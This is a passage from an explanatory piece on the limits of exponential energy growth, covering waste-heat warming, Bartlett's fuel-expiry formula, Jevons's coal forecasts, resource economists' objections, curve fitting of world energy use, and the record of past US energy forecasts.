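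Common Dreams (2009) reported several objections to Chaisson's work. Yangyang Liu, an atmospheric scientist, said that energy use might level off and that machines would probably become more efficient. The possibility of levelling off weakens any forecast of this kind, but not the claim that growth cannot continue forever. Efficiency helps only if people do not use the savings to do more. Even if technology somehow cut the heat from each unit of energy to a tenth, two percent annual growth would return total heat to its original level in 116 years.

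Other critics worried that the subject would distract people from greenhouse gases. Chaisson conceded that waste heat was "not important now". Flanner agreed that it was minor, but said that at the then-current growth rate, waste heat would match the greenhouse effect of human emissions in 200 years.

### What the simple model leaves out

The formula probably underestimates the warming because it keeps the albedo and the greenhouse effect fixed. As the Earth warms, the air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight. The formula gives 1.1°C of warming for 3.7 watts per square metre, whereas climate scientists expect about 3°C from doubling carbon dioxide, which traps a similar amount of heat. Balbi and Lingam accept that the real warming would probably be greater and treat their dates as upper limits.

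At two percent growth, however, the correction is fairly small. If each watt per square metre caused 2.7 times as much warming, the dates for the first few degrees would come about 50 years sooner. The table's rows for higher temperatures are less certain, because water vapour could then trap so much infrared that much less waste heat would push the Earth into the moist greenhouse state.

The oceans take a long time to warm, so the surface temperature lags behind the heat that people release. The formula gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, and the actual temperature in any given year would be lower. While waste heat keeps growing, the oceans would delay the warming but could not prevent it.

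### Why solar and wind power are partly exempt

Using fossil fuels and uranium adds heat to the Earth's surface because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. A solar panel turns some sunlight into electricity, which later becomes heat, but the surface beneath it would have turned the same light into heat anyway. The panel adds heat only if it is darker than that surface and absorbs light that would have been reflected.

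If the panels have an albedo of A_s and collect a power P per square metre of the Earth, the extra heat is

Q_s = P × (A − A_s)/(1 − A_s)

The extra heat is 30 percent of the power collected if the panels are perfectly black (A_s = 0), and zero if they are as reflective as the surface they replace.

Balbi and Lingam call this a lower bound because P includes all the light the panels absorb, as if all of it became useful power. A black panel that turns 20 percent of sunlight into electricity, on ground that reflects 30 percent, would add 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. A fuel-burning power plant would add more, 2.7 units, at the 37 percent efficiency that Chaisson gives as typical.

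Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculated how long solar power could delay overheating, using 12 K of warming as their limit. At two percent growth, energy from sources other than the Sun would cause that much warming by 2370. Using only solar power, with perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, would delay the date to about 2430, when the panels would cover 40 percent of the planet. Panels no darker than the Earth as a whole would cause no warming, but they would cover the entire planet by about 2460.

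Solar power collected on Earth cannot exceed the sunlight that arrives. If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, the formula gives warming of 27 K, far above the 6 K threshold but short of 42 K. Growth beyond that would need energy from elsewhere. Sunlight collected in space and beamed down would otherwise have missed the Earth, so all of it would add heat. Chaisson calculates that four percent more sunlight would warm the planet by 3°C.

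Wind and hydroelectric power add no heat overall. The Sun already drives the winds and lifts the water that fills rivers, and friction would turn that motion into heat even without turbines. But winds and rivers carry only a small part of the energy in sunlight, so growing demand would exceed what they can supply sooner. Geothermal power does add heat, because it brings heat up from the Earth's interior much faster than the heat would rise on its own.

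### Shading the Earth or moving industry into space

People could also try to offset waste heat by blocking some sunlight with reflective particles in the air or shades in space. After 320 years of two percent annual growth, they would have to block almost nine percent of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs. After 443 years they would have to block all of it, leaving none for crops or solar panels, and further growth would warm the planet anyway. Mullan and Haqq-Misra add that running such a scheme would take energy.

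Moving industry off the planet is more promising. Waste heat is limited per square metre, so a civilisation that spread its energy use over a larger area could use more in total. Balbi and Lingam suggest putting energy-hungry work in open space or on lifeless worlds, where heating does less harm. Energy use on Earth would still have to level off. They estimate that making another planet habitable could take up to 100,000 years with present capabilities, while one percent annual growth in energy use would make Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years.

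## How long does a fixed stock of fuel last when its use keeps growing?

Sunlight and waste heat limit how fast people can use energy. For coal, oil, gas and uranium, the total amount in the ground is also limited. A deposit that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use would last only 153 years if use grew by two percent a year. This calculation assumes that the amount of usable fuel is fixed, but resource economists have good evidence against that assumption.

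### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount, such as the tonnes of coal in a coalfield, while a flow is a rate, such as the 122,000 TW of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Using sunlight today doesn't reduce the supply tomorrow, so people could use it at a steady rate for as long as the Sun shines. Burning coal reduces the amount left, so even a low, steady rate of use will eventually exhaust the stock. But the size of the stock doesn't limit how fast people can use it, and they can burn coal as fast as they can dig it up.

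Some resources have features of both. A forest supplies wood indefinitely if people cut no more than grows back, but they deplete it if they cut faster. *Depletion, Exhaustibility, And Conservation*, a text on mineral economics, makes the same point about renewable resources in general.

### The expiry-time formula

Let R be the size of a stock and r₀ the amount people use each year now. At constant use, the stock lasts N = R / r₀ years. Now suppose that use grows at a continuous rate k, which is 0.0198 for growth of two percent a year. After t years, yearly use is r₀eᵏᵗ. Adding up all the use between now and year T gives

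(r₀ / k)(eᵏᵀ − 1)

The stock runs out when this total equals R. Dividing both sides by r₀ and rearranging gives eᵏᵀ = 1 + kN, and taking logarithms gives the expiry time:

T = (1/k) ln(1 + kN)

Bartlett derived this formula in his 1978 paper on the energy crisis. He later learned that R. T. Robiscoe had published it in 1973, and apologised in *Arithmetic, Population, and Energy*.

| Years the stock lasts at today's use | At 1% growth | At 2% growth | At 3% growth | Use in the final year, at 2% growth |
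|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 years | 9.1 years | 8.8 years | 1.2 times today's |
| 100 | 69 years | 55 years | 47 years | 3 times |
| 1,000 | 241 years | 153 years | 116 years | 21 times |
| 10,000 | 463 years | 267 years | 193 years | 199 times |
| 1 million | 925 years | 500 years | 348 years | 20,000 times |

Bartlett's own table gives 152 and 265 years for the third and fourth rows at two percent, because he set k to exactly 0.02.

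Growth in use barely shortens the life of a fuel stock that would last ten years at a constant rate of use, but a stock that would last a million years runs out in five centuries. As with the ceilings on sunlight, doubling a large stock makes it last only about one doubling time longer.

The formula also works for shrinking use, with a negative k. If people cut their use of a 100-year stock by one percent every year, the stock would never run out, although after 500 years they would use less than one percent of today's amount. Bartlett called this "sustained availability" and proposed it as a way for countries to manage their fuel.

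### Why each doubling uses as much as all earlier history

If use has grown at a steady rate for a very long time, total use so far is r₀ / k. At two percent growth, that is about 50 years of use at today's rate. Over the next doubling time, about 35 years, the factor eᵏᵀ rises from one to two, so the formula for total use gives (r₀ / k)(2 − 1) = r₀ / k. People would therefore use as much in those 35 years as in all of history before them.

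Bartlett illustrates this with the legend of a chessboard that holds one grain of wheat on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. The fourth square holds eight grains, one more than the first three together.

A friend once tried to reassure Bartlett that the United States still had at least as much undiscovered oil as it had ever used. Americans had been using oil for about 120 years, so the friend expected the new oil to last another 120. Bartlett replied that it would last one doubling time, or about a decade. His answer assumed that rapid growth would continue. But even with no further growth, the oil would have lasted only about 29 years, because Americans had used so little oil in the early decades.

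### Bartlett's calculation for American coal

When Bartlett first used the formula to work out how long American coal would last, he got 44 years. He thought his new pocket calculator was broken, so he checked the answer with logarithm tables and got 44 again.

His 1978 paper starts from production of 0.5 billion tonnes in 1972 and two estimates of the remaining coal, 340 billion and 1,436 billion tonnes. At constant production, these would last 680 and 2,872 years. At three percent growth, they would last 102 and 149 years, and at five percent growth, 71 and 99 years. The larger estimate is more than four times the smaller one, but at five percent growth it adds only 28 years.

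Bartlett was responding to claims that the United States had enough coal for 500 years. A report to Congress had made that claim with the condition "at current levels of output". Coal advertisements left out the condition, while the Carter administration was aiming for growth in coal output of about five percent a year. Bartlett was right that the coal could not last 500 years at that rate of growth.

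The same paper shows that growth in the use of a fuel can end long before the fuel runs out. American coal production grew by 6.69 percent a year from the end of the Civil War to about 1910. If that growth had continued, the coal would have run out around 1967 by the smaller estimate of the supply and around 1990 by the larger. Instead, production stayed roughly level for 60 years because oil and gas met the growing demand for energy.

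### Jevons on British coal

More than a century before Bartlett, the economist William Stanley Jevons did a similar calculation for Britain in *The Coal Question* (1865). He used official records, which began only in 1854. British mines produced 64.7 million tons of coal that year and 86.3 million in 1863, an average growth rate of 3.26 percent a year. Because output rose and fell with trade, he also compared two boom years, 1854 and 1861, got 3.7 percent, and settled on 3.5 percent.

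At that rate, coal use would rise from 83.6 million tons in 1861 to 2,607.5 million in 1961. Over 110 years, Britain would use 102.7 billion tons. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that the country had 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface, so Jevons concluded that growth would exhaust it in "rather more than a century". Bartlett's formula gives 103 years, whereas the coal would last 993 years if use stayed at the 1861 rate. Jevons's estimate agrees with the formula because he used the same kind of integral to work out the total in a footnote.

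Jevons also saw that the exact size of the stock made little difference. He thought that 50% more coal would delay the peak by perhaps a generation. According to the formula, it would delay exhaustion by less than 12 years.

According to Hansard (1962), the record of Parliament, Britain used 190 million tons of coal in 1961, about seven percent of Jevons's figure. Its total energy use, including oil, hydroelectricity and nuclear power, was equivalent to 264 million tons of coal, about a tenth of his figure. Jevons counted all coal mined, including exports, but this hardly changes the comparison, because Hansard gives production in 1962 as 199 million tons.

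Jevons's figure for 1961 was almost 14 times too high, but he was arguing that growth had to stop, not forecasting that it would continue. He wrote that he was "far from asserting" that Britain would mine to 4,000 feet in little more than a century, and concluded that the country could "never advance to the higher amounts of consumption supposed". Murphy made the same kind of argument with the calculation about the Sun and the Galaxy.

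Many readers missed the distinction. In the preface to the second edition, Jevons complained that a newspaper correspondent had credited him with predicting a British population of 576 million in 1961. He also wrote that the mines were "literally inexhaustible", because coal would become too expensive to dig long before anyone reached the bottom.

Jevons did expect growth to slow noticeably well within a century, and he thought more expensive coal might threaten British industry within a lifetime. He thought it moderate to assume that growth might stop within 50 years, with coal use at about four times its 1860s level. This was close. Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019) puts peak production at 292 million tonnes in 1913, about 3.4 times the 1861 level.

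He was wrong about what would follow. He saw no substitute for coal, and he treated petroleum as a product of special kinds of coal that would soon run out. He also called large-scale coal imports a commercial impossibility, but from 2001 Britain imported more coal than it mined. By then, oil, gas and nuclear power had replaced coal for most uses. DUKES's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026), part of the British government's energy statistics, puts production in 2025 at 120,000 tonnes, even though plenty of coal is still in the ground.

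### The economists' reply

Bartlett recalled that a colleague in economics read his paper and told him it was "all wrong", but could not name a specific error. The oil economist Morris Adelman could name one, and wrote in *Mineral Depletion, with Special Reference to Petroleum* (1990) that "there is no fixed stock, only a flow into current inventory".

He used "inventory" to mean reserves, the fuel that companies have located and can extract at a profit with current technology. Companies replenish reserves by spending money on exploration and wells. Dividing reserves by yearly use shows how many years the present inventory would last if use stayed constant, but that inventory may be a small part of what people will eventually extract.

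*Sustainable Growth and Valuation of Mineral Reserves* (Adelman, 1994) describes the Kern River oil field in California, which had 54 million barrels of reserves in 1942, after 43 years of production. Over the next 44 years it produced 736 million barrels, and it still had 970 million left. Engineers had learned more about the same field's geology and how to get the oil out.

Adelman admits that Kern River is unusual, but much larger areas show the same pattern. Adelman and Lynch (1997), in *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism*, report that all the countries outside OPEC, the group of major oil exporters, together had reserves of 29 billion barrels in 1944. By the end of 1995 they had produced another 433 billion and still had reserves of 231 billion. Reserve figures are unreliable in many countries, but most of this increase is oil that companies had already pumped.

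Prices help explain the increase. When a fuel becomes scarce, its price rises, which makes it worthwhile to search for new deposits and to work poorer ones. A higher price also encourages customers to use less or switch to something else. If extraction costs more than customers will pay, it stops, and the rest of the fuel stays in the ground. Adelman compares this with the market for vinyl records, whose production rose and fell even though more records could always have been made.

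Better technology can lower costs faster than depletion raises them, so prices do not have to keep rising. Adelman, who describes this as a tug-of-war, examined the inflation-adjusted prices of six metals from 1938 to 1990. He found clear falls for aluminium, lead and iron ore and a clear rise for tin. The trends for zinc and copper were borderline, one down and one up. This is good evidence that depletion does not always raise prices, but half a century of data cannot show that technology will always offset it.

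The reply is a strong objection to using today's reserves in Bartlett's formula to predict when a fuel will run out. N is likely to be too low, and people may switch to another fuel long before the expiry date, as they did in Britain and the United States. But the reply does not show that use can grow exponentially forever. Adelman and Lynch accept this, writing of the industry's success in outpacing depletion that "no law says this must continue forever".

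### What the formula shows when reserves grow

Suppose that companies always keep 50 years' worth of reserves while use grows by two percent a year. The reserves must also grow by two percent a year, so each year companies have to replace the fuel people used and add another two percent of the reserves, which is one more year's use. They must therefore find twice as much as people use, and the amount has to double every 35 years. If this had gone on for a long time, they would need to find as much in each doubling time as in all earlier history. Discoveries must grow exponentially just to keep N at 50, even though a constant N can look reassuring.

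To allow for future discoveries, N can include all the fuel that people could ever extract, including fuel not yet found. T is then the longest time that steady growth could last. Nobody knows the true value of N, but even a large error in it has a limited effect on T. If N were a million years instead of 10,000, two percent growth could last about 230 years longer.

Bartlett calculated how long oil would last if the entire Earth were made of it. At the 1970 rate of use, it would last 410 billion years. If use kept growing by 7.04 percent a year, as world oil production had since 1890, the oil would last 342 years. At two percent growth, it would last about 1,150 years.

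Better technology could also get more energy from each tonne of fuel, as nuclear reactors do compared with coal plants. That would raise N, but there is a physical limit. Even if people could turn the Earth's whole mass into energy, two percent growth from today's 600 EJ a year would use it up in about 2,240 years.

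## Has energy use really grown exponentially?

Energy use has grown only roughly exponentially. The world used about 30 times as much energy in 2000 as in 1800, an average growth rate of 1.7 percent a year. But growth was close to zero in one decade and above four percent in others, and since the 1960s a straight line has fitted the yearly totals as well as an exponential curve. Curves that fit the past equally well can give very different forecasts, so the record alone is not enough to predict how long growth will last.

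### The record since 1650

Murphy's growth rate of 2.9 percent a year for the United States is based on data for 1650 to 2009, which he plots in Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy*. The data come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and include firewood, the country's main fuel until about 1885. They exclude horses, waterwheels and sailing ships, for which there are no good measurements, according to EIA's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026). Leaving them out makes early energy use look too low and growth too fast, but the effect is small over such a long period. If Americans had used twice as much energy in 1650 as the data show, the average growth rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

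Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000* gives an estimate of world energy use for every tenth year. The growth rates in the table come from those estimates, except for the last row, which comes from the Energy Institute.

| Period | Average growth a year | Growth over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.9% | 1.6 times |
| 1850–1900 | 1.6% | 2.3 times |
| 1900–1950 | 1.4% | 2.0 times |
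| 1950–1970 | 4.5% | 2.4 times |
| 1970–2000 | 1.9% | 1.8 times |
| 2015–2025 | 1.4% | 1.15 times |

If growth had been exponential, the rate would be the same in every row. The rate was lowest between 1910 and 1920, at 0.1 percent a year, and highest in the 1950s and 1960s, when energy use doubled in about 16 years. Growth slowed after 1970 and picked up again around 2000 as China industrialised. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2022), in *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history*, report a 2.8-fold increase from 1970 to 2019, or 2.1 percent a year. Two percent is a fair summary of the past half century, but a little high for the past two centuries and for the past decade. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) gives an average of 1.4 percent a year for the decade before 2025.

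The early figures are partly guesswork. Firewood and other biomass supplied 98 percent of the world's energy in 1800 and more than 90 percent until 1843. Records of how much people burned are scarce, so for most regions the researchers multiplied the estimated population by an assumed amount per person. For Asia, which used half of the world's energy in 1800, they assumed the same amount per person for the whole nineteenth century. Much of the estimated growth before 1850 is therefore population growth multiplied by a constant.

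Whether the total includes biomass matters even more. Without biomass, the totals in the same table grew by about 3.6 percent a year from 1800 to 2000, twice as fast as with it, because coal use started from almost nothing. Two forecasters could therefore use the same figures and project growth at either rate.

### More people and more energy per person

Energy use can grow because there are more people or because each person uses more. From 1800 to 2000, according to the Encyclopédie de l'énergie, population grew by 1.0 percent a year and energy use by 1.7 percent, so use per person grew by about 0.7 percent. Population growth accounts for nearly 60 percent of the growth rate of energy use. In North America, population growth, largely from immigration, accounted for almost all the growth in energy use in the early nineteenth century. Population and energy use there both grew about fivefold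 between 1800 and 1850.

This matters for forecasts because many demographers expect the world's population to stop growing this century. If it did, and use per person kept rising by 0.7 percent a year, total energy use would double every 100 years instead of every 41.

In the United States, energy use per person fell by 0.4 percent a year from 2015 to 2025, while total use rose by 0.2 percent a year, according to the Energy Institute. EIA figures show that total use was highest in 2007, at 99 quads, and was 96 quads in 2025. (A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 1.06 EJ.) If use had grown by 2.9 percent a year after 2007, it would have reached 166 quads by 2025.

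Growth has recently picked up a little. American energy use rose by two percent in 2025, and IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) ranks that year's growth as the second highest since 2000, excluding rebounds after recessions. The IEA attributes the increase to data centres, industry and cold weather, though the effect of the weather may be temporary.

Trade may explain part of the long flat period. As a reader of Do the Math pointed out, Americans now import many goods they used to make, and the energy used to make them counts towards the exporting country's total.

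Nearly all of the world's recent growth has come from outside the rich countries. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, energy use fell by 0.2 percent a year from 2015 to 2025, while in the rest of the world it grew by 2.4 percent a year. If world energy use kept growing at 1.4 percent a year, it would reach 76 TW after a century. If the OECD and the rest of the world each continued at their own rates instead, it would reach 135 TW, because the faster-growing part would come to make up nearly all of the total. Growth in poorer countries will probably slow as they catch up. In China, it slowed to 1.7 percent in 2025, according to the IEA.

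### A straight line fits the past 60 years equally well

In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, the astronomer Gurovich fits an exponential curve and a straight line to the world's annual energy use from 1965 to 2024. Energy use rose from about 5 TW in 1965 to 20.16 TW in 2024, the latter slightly higher than the Energy Institute's figure. The best exponential curve grows by 2.01 percent a year, and the best straight line adds 0.244 TW a year.

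Both have an R² of 0.987, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. It is a weak test here because almost any smoothly rising curve scores well when the totals rise nearly every year. Gurovich therefore also compares the curves with the Widely Applicable Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model would predict new data of the same kind. The straight line did better by 5.5 points, but the standard error of that difference was about 18, so it could easily be due to chance.

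Gurovich estimates that the growth rate is between 1.94 and 2.08 percent but acknowledges that the true range is wider. The calculation treats each year's deviation from the curve as independent, but fast and slow years tend to come in runs, so the 60 totals hold less information than 60 independent measurements would.

Growth was also much faster at the start of the period. Energy use rose from 5 to 20 TW in 59 years, an average of 2.4 percent a year, but the fitted curve grows at 2.01 percent because a single rate can't match a rapid rise followed by a slower one. The slowdown was clearest in oil use. The Energy Institute puts its growth at 7.8 percent a year before the price shock of 1973 and 2.2 percent from then until 1979. Oil use then fell and took ten years to recover. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have reached its 2025 level by the mid-1980s.

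Gurovich sometimes calls the growth in total energy use "sub-exponential", but the test doesn't show this. If the data fit a straight line and an exponential curve equally well, they are not evidence that growth was slower than exponential. Gurovich also rejects the exponential curve because it rises every year, whereas energy use fell in years such as 2009 and 2020, but the straight line also rises every year, so those falls count equally against both. The test does rule out the one percent growth that Kardashev assumed.

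The choice between the two curves makes an enormous difference later on. The table extends both from 20.16 TW in 2024.

| Years after 2024 | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.6 TW | 24.6 TW |
| 50 | 32 TW | 55 TW |
| 100 | 45 TW | 150 TW |
| 300 | 93 TW | 8,400 TW |

Waste heat would warm the Earth by 6°C if energy use reached 10,400 TW. Energy use would take about 310 years to reach that level if it followed the exponential curve, and about 42,500 years if it followed the straight line.

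Growth over the past decade looks more linear than exponential. The Energy Institute's totals rose by an average of 7.65 EJ a year from 2015 to 2025. That is 0.242 TW a year, almost exactly the slope of Gurovich's line, whereas two percent growth would have added about 0.36 TW a year. But a decade is a short test, and this one included the pandemic.

Another decade or two of data may be enough to tell the two curves in the table apart, though forecasters would still have many other curves to choose from. By 2034 the two curves will be 2 TW apart, while the yearly totals since 1965 have typically differed from the fitted line by only about half a terawatt.

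### The logistic curve

Many kinds of growth look exponential at first and then level off. The usual model for this is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. *Quis pendit ipsa pretia*, a study of Facebook's value, fits it to the company's number of users. In *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011), the equation is

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

P is the current level, dP/dt is the rate at which it is rising, r is the initial growth rate and K is the maximum. While P is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When P reaches half of K, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of r, and the amount added each year is at its highest. At K, growth stops. Starting from P₀, the solution is

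P(t) = KP₀eʳᵗ / (K + P₀(eʳᵗ − 1))

K is hard to estimate from early data. Suppose energy use starts at 5 TW and reaches 20 TW after 60 years, roughly as it did between 1965 and 2024. A logistic curve with a maximum of 200 TW passes through both points if r is 2.44 percent, and so does one with a maximum of 2,000 TW if r is 2.32 percent.

| Years from the start | Maximum of 200 TW | Maximum of 2,000 TW |
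|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 TW | 5.0 TW |
| 30 | 10.1 TW | 10.0 TW |
| 60 | 20.0 TW | 20.0 TW |
| 160 | 112 TW | 187 TW |
| 260 | 187 TW | 1,030 TW |

The curves stay within about 1.2 percent of each other for the first 60 years. Gurovich assumes errors of 5 to 10 percent in the world totals before 1980 and 1 to 2 percent after 2000, so it would be almost impossible to tell from such data which curve was right. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) describes the same problem in another logistic model, where data from only the early and middle parts of the curve left a very wide range of possible maxima.

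A reader pointed out to Murphy that American energy use had stopped growing exponentially around 1980. In a 2011 follow-up on Do the Math, he fitted a logistic curve to yearly use, and it levelled off at 4.4 TW. He then fitted another to the total energy used since the record began, which would make sense if nearly all of it came from a limited stock of fossil fuel. Yearly use is the slope of this second curve, so it peaks in 2009 at just over 3.1 TW and then falls towards zero.

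Both versions fitted recent data far better than the exponential curve did, but Murphy could not tell from the data which was better. Newer data have not settled the question. If both curves began with growth of about three percent a year, they would give roughly 3.6 and 2.9 TW for 2025. Americans used about 3.2 TW that year, which falls between the two.

Even the exponential rate depended on how Murphy fitted the curve. He got 3.0 percent a year on a logarithmic scale and 1.8 percent on an ordinary one. On a logarithmic scale, a ten percent error counts the same in 1700 as in 2000. On an ordinary scale, errors count by their size in watts, so the fit depends almost entirely on recent decades, when energy use was high and growing slowly.

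Replacing an exponential forecast with a logistic one can introduce a new bias. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, fitting procedures tend to make a logistic curve level off as early and at as low a maximum as possible, especially when the data are noisy. A forecaster who distrusts exponential growth could therefore predict that it will end sooner than it does.

Logistic curves work much better once most of the growth is over. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits one to the total oil that American companies have produced by conventional methods. The data cover 85 percent of the curve, and the estimated maximum is uncertain by only 2.8 percent either way. Yearly production followed the curve's slope fairly closely, apart from a temporary rise between 2012 and 2017.

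But that maximum applies only to conventional oil. Companies also learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock. According to the Energy Institute, the United States produced almost as much oil in 2025 as Saudi Arabia and Russia combined. The conventional curve could therefore be accurate for conventional oil and still be useless for forecasting the country's total oil supply.

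*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) argues that the first people to buy a new technology may behave quite differently from everyone else. If so, early sales don't show how many people will eventually buy it, and a formula that gives a precise maximum only makes the forecaster too confident. Forecasts of energy use have a similar problem. In 1900, Western Europe and North America used just over half of the world's energy, and a curve fitted to their coal use could not have shown how much energy China would need a century later.

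### Growth at a falling percentage rate

Energy use could also rise every year without ever passing a certain level. Suppose that growth starts at two percent a year and the rate then shrinks by one percent of itself each year, to 1.98 percent, 1.96 percent and so on. If r₀ is the initial rate and d is the rate at which it shrinks, the level after t years is

P(t) = P₀ exp[(r₀/d)(1 − e⁻ᵈᵗ)]

As t increases, the last term shrinks towards zero, so P approaches P₀ times e to the power r₀/d. Here r₀/d is 0.02/0.01, or 2, and e² is 7.4, so energy use would never exceed 7.4 times its starting level. Starting from 19 TW, the limit is 140 TW, which constant two percent growth would pass after 101 years.

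| Years from now | Constant 2% growth | Rate shrinks by 1% of itself a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 TW | 23 TW |
| 50 | 51 TW | 42 TW |
| 100 | 138 TW | 67 TW |
| 200 | 1,000 TW | 107 TW |
| 500 | 380,000 TW | 139 TW |

After ten years the growth rate would still be 1.8 percent. Analysts would struggle to notice such a small change, because growth varies by several percentage points from year to year. They could easily keep describing growth as two percent a year while energy use was on its way to levelling off.

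A total can eventually pass any level even while its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, as happens when it grows in a straight line. The total stays below a limit only if all the future yearly rates add up to a finite number. They do in the example, where the sum is about 2, or 200 percent, but not in straight-line growth.

The limit also depends heavily on how fast the growth rate shrinks. If the growth rate shrank each year by 0.5% of its previous value, the limit would be 55 times today's level, or about 1,040 TW. If it shrank by 2% instead, the limit would be 2.7 times today's level, or about 52 TW.

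The growth rate of energy use fell from 4.5 percent a year in 1950–1970 to 1.4 percent in 2015–2025. If it kept shrinking at that pace, energy use would never exceed about 39 TW. But that calculation starts from the fastest growth in the record, and starting from the 1.9 percent of 1970–2000 instead gives a limit of about 85 TW. Neither limit is a good forecast. Growth has not slowed smoothly, so extending the slowdown can be as misleading as extending steady growth.

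### What a good fit can tell a forecaster

A curve that fits past energy use well is most useful for predicting the next few years. Power stations, buildings and factories last for decades, so energy use rarely changes direction quickly. In Gurovich's comparison, the straight line and the exponential curve still agree to within ten percent after a decade. A fit can also show that a proposed growth rate does not match the past, as it did for Kardashev's one percent.

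Past data are little help in choosing between curves that match the past but separate later. A longer record doesn't always help either, because the causes of growth can change. Do the Math's *Ruthless Extrapolation* gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. For a few hundred years, ships became faster by a fairly steady 1.2 percent a year. Extending that trend to 2012 gives a crossing of 37 hours, which ships could not manage and aeroplanes beat easily. In the age of aircraft, crossing speeds improved by 5.7 percent a year, until Concorde took a little over three hours. Extending that second trend gives a crossing of 19 minutes by 2012 and travel faster than light by 2200. Instead, Concorde cost too much to run, and passengers went back to slower planes.

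An exponential curve and a straight line fit the past 60 years of energy use equally well. Physical limits rule out the exponential curve over several centuries, but over the next 50 years both curves stay far below the ceilings set by sunlight and waste heat. To choose between them for that period, a forecaster needs evidence about what drives energy use, such as population, how much energy people want and what it costs.

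## How have energy forecasts that extended past growth turned out?

Forecasters who extended past growth over several decades usually expected too much energy use. In 1972, for example, US government forecasters assumed that American energy use would keep growing by 3.6 percent a year and reach 201 EJ in 2000. Americans used about 105 EJ in 2000. But forecasters have also failed to predict the rapid growth of shale gas and solar power, so they can't correct their errors simply by assuming slower growth.

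Researchers have checked American forecasts especially closely, and all the figures below are for the United States.

### Forecasts for the year 2000

Forecasters in the 1970s often chose 2000 as their end point because it was a round number. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, added actual US energy use in 2000, 105 EJ, to a Department of Energy chart summarising dozens of these forecasts. It was at the very bottom of the range, and almost every forecaster had considered such a low total implausible.

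The table gives six forecasts for 2000. The first four come from Craig and colleagues, and the last two from Joskow's *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years* (2003), which looked back at studies for the Ford Foundation and for Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute.

| Forecast | Year made | Energy use in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFF, medium projection | 1963 | 141 EJ | 34% too high |
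| Dupree and West, Interior Department | 1972 | 201 EJ | 91% too high |
| Dupree, revised after the 1973 oil embargo | 1975 | 172 EJ | 64% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 EJ | 60% too high |
| Ford Foundation | 1979 | 127 EJ | 21% too high |
| RFF, middle projection | 1979 | 120 EJ | 15% too high |

Craig and colleagues give actual use as 105 EJ in one place and 103 EJ in others, but the difference hardly changes the percentages.

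The Interior Department's forecast that energy use would grow 3.6 percent a year to 201 EJ in 2000 implies that Americans used about 75 EJ in 1972. Actual use in 2000 was 105 EJ, which implies growth of about 1.2 percent a year. The assumed rate was 2.4 percentage points too high, and over 28 years that error compounded into a total almost twice the real one. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002) describes the 201 EJ as the government's last official forecast before the oil embargo of 1973, whereas Jevons had extended the growth of British coal use to argue that such growth must stop.

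The two forecasts in the last rows of the table were fairly close to the actual total, mainly because Americans were already using most of the forecast amount when the studies began. Joskow also compared forecast growth with actual growth. The two studies forecast that energy use would rise by 40 to 45 quads between 1976 and 2000, but it rose by 25. They overestimated the total by 15 to 20 percent and the growth by 60 to 80 percent.

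The main exception was a scenario that the physicist Amory Lovins published in the 1970s to show that the country could manage with much less energy by using it more efficiently, and could switch to renewable sources. His total for 2000 was almost exactly right. But his scenario had energy use falling by then, whereas actual use had risen by 1.7 percent a year since 1990, and most of the country's energy still came from fossil fuels. Lovins was right about how much efficiency could achieve, but one matching total is weak evidence for the rest of his scenario.

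### Why the forecasts were too high

For several decades before 1973, energy use rose in step with economic output, and forecasters assumed this would continue. Arab oil exporters imposed an embargo that year, and a second oil shock followed in 1979. Prices rose, households and companies found ways to use less energy, and energy use stopped keeping pace with output.

The economy also grew more slowly than some earlier forecasters had expected, but this can't explain the error in RFF's 1979 forecast. Joskow found that the economy grew by about 3.2 percent a year, as RFF had assumed, and that the population reached 280 million instead of the expected 260 million. Energy use was still lower than forecast. The largest error was in industry, which used 32.6 quads in 2000 instead of the 47.4 RFF had expected. RFF had assumed that manufacturing would grow faster than the rest of the economy, but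 manufacturing's share of output fell from 22.5 percent in 1978 to 15.8 percent in 2000.

Wrong price assumptions don't explain the errors. The economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual ones in 2000, yet their forecast was 60 percent too high. In a later test cited by Craig and colleagues, similar models gave the correct total only when the researchers entered energy prices several times higher than the real ones. The researchers concluded that the models had failed because they left out the effect of economic conditions on technology.

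A review of electric utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982 found that elaborate statistical models using factors such as prices and incomes did no better than simple trends and human judgement.

Some forecasts may have been wrong partly because people acted on them. If a forecast of shortages persuades a government to set efficiency standards, energy use may end up below the forecast. Craig and colleagues cite interviews with energy experts as evidence that some of the forecasts influenced policy. Nobody knows how much of the error this influence accounts for.

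### Electricity and the nuclear boom

Electricity use grew even faster than total energy use. For decades before 1973 it grew about seven percent a year, doubling about every ten years. Utilities expected this to continue and ordered power stations to match.

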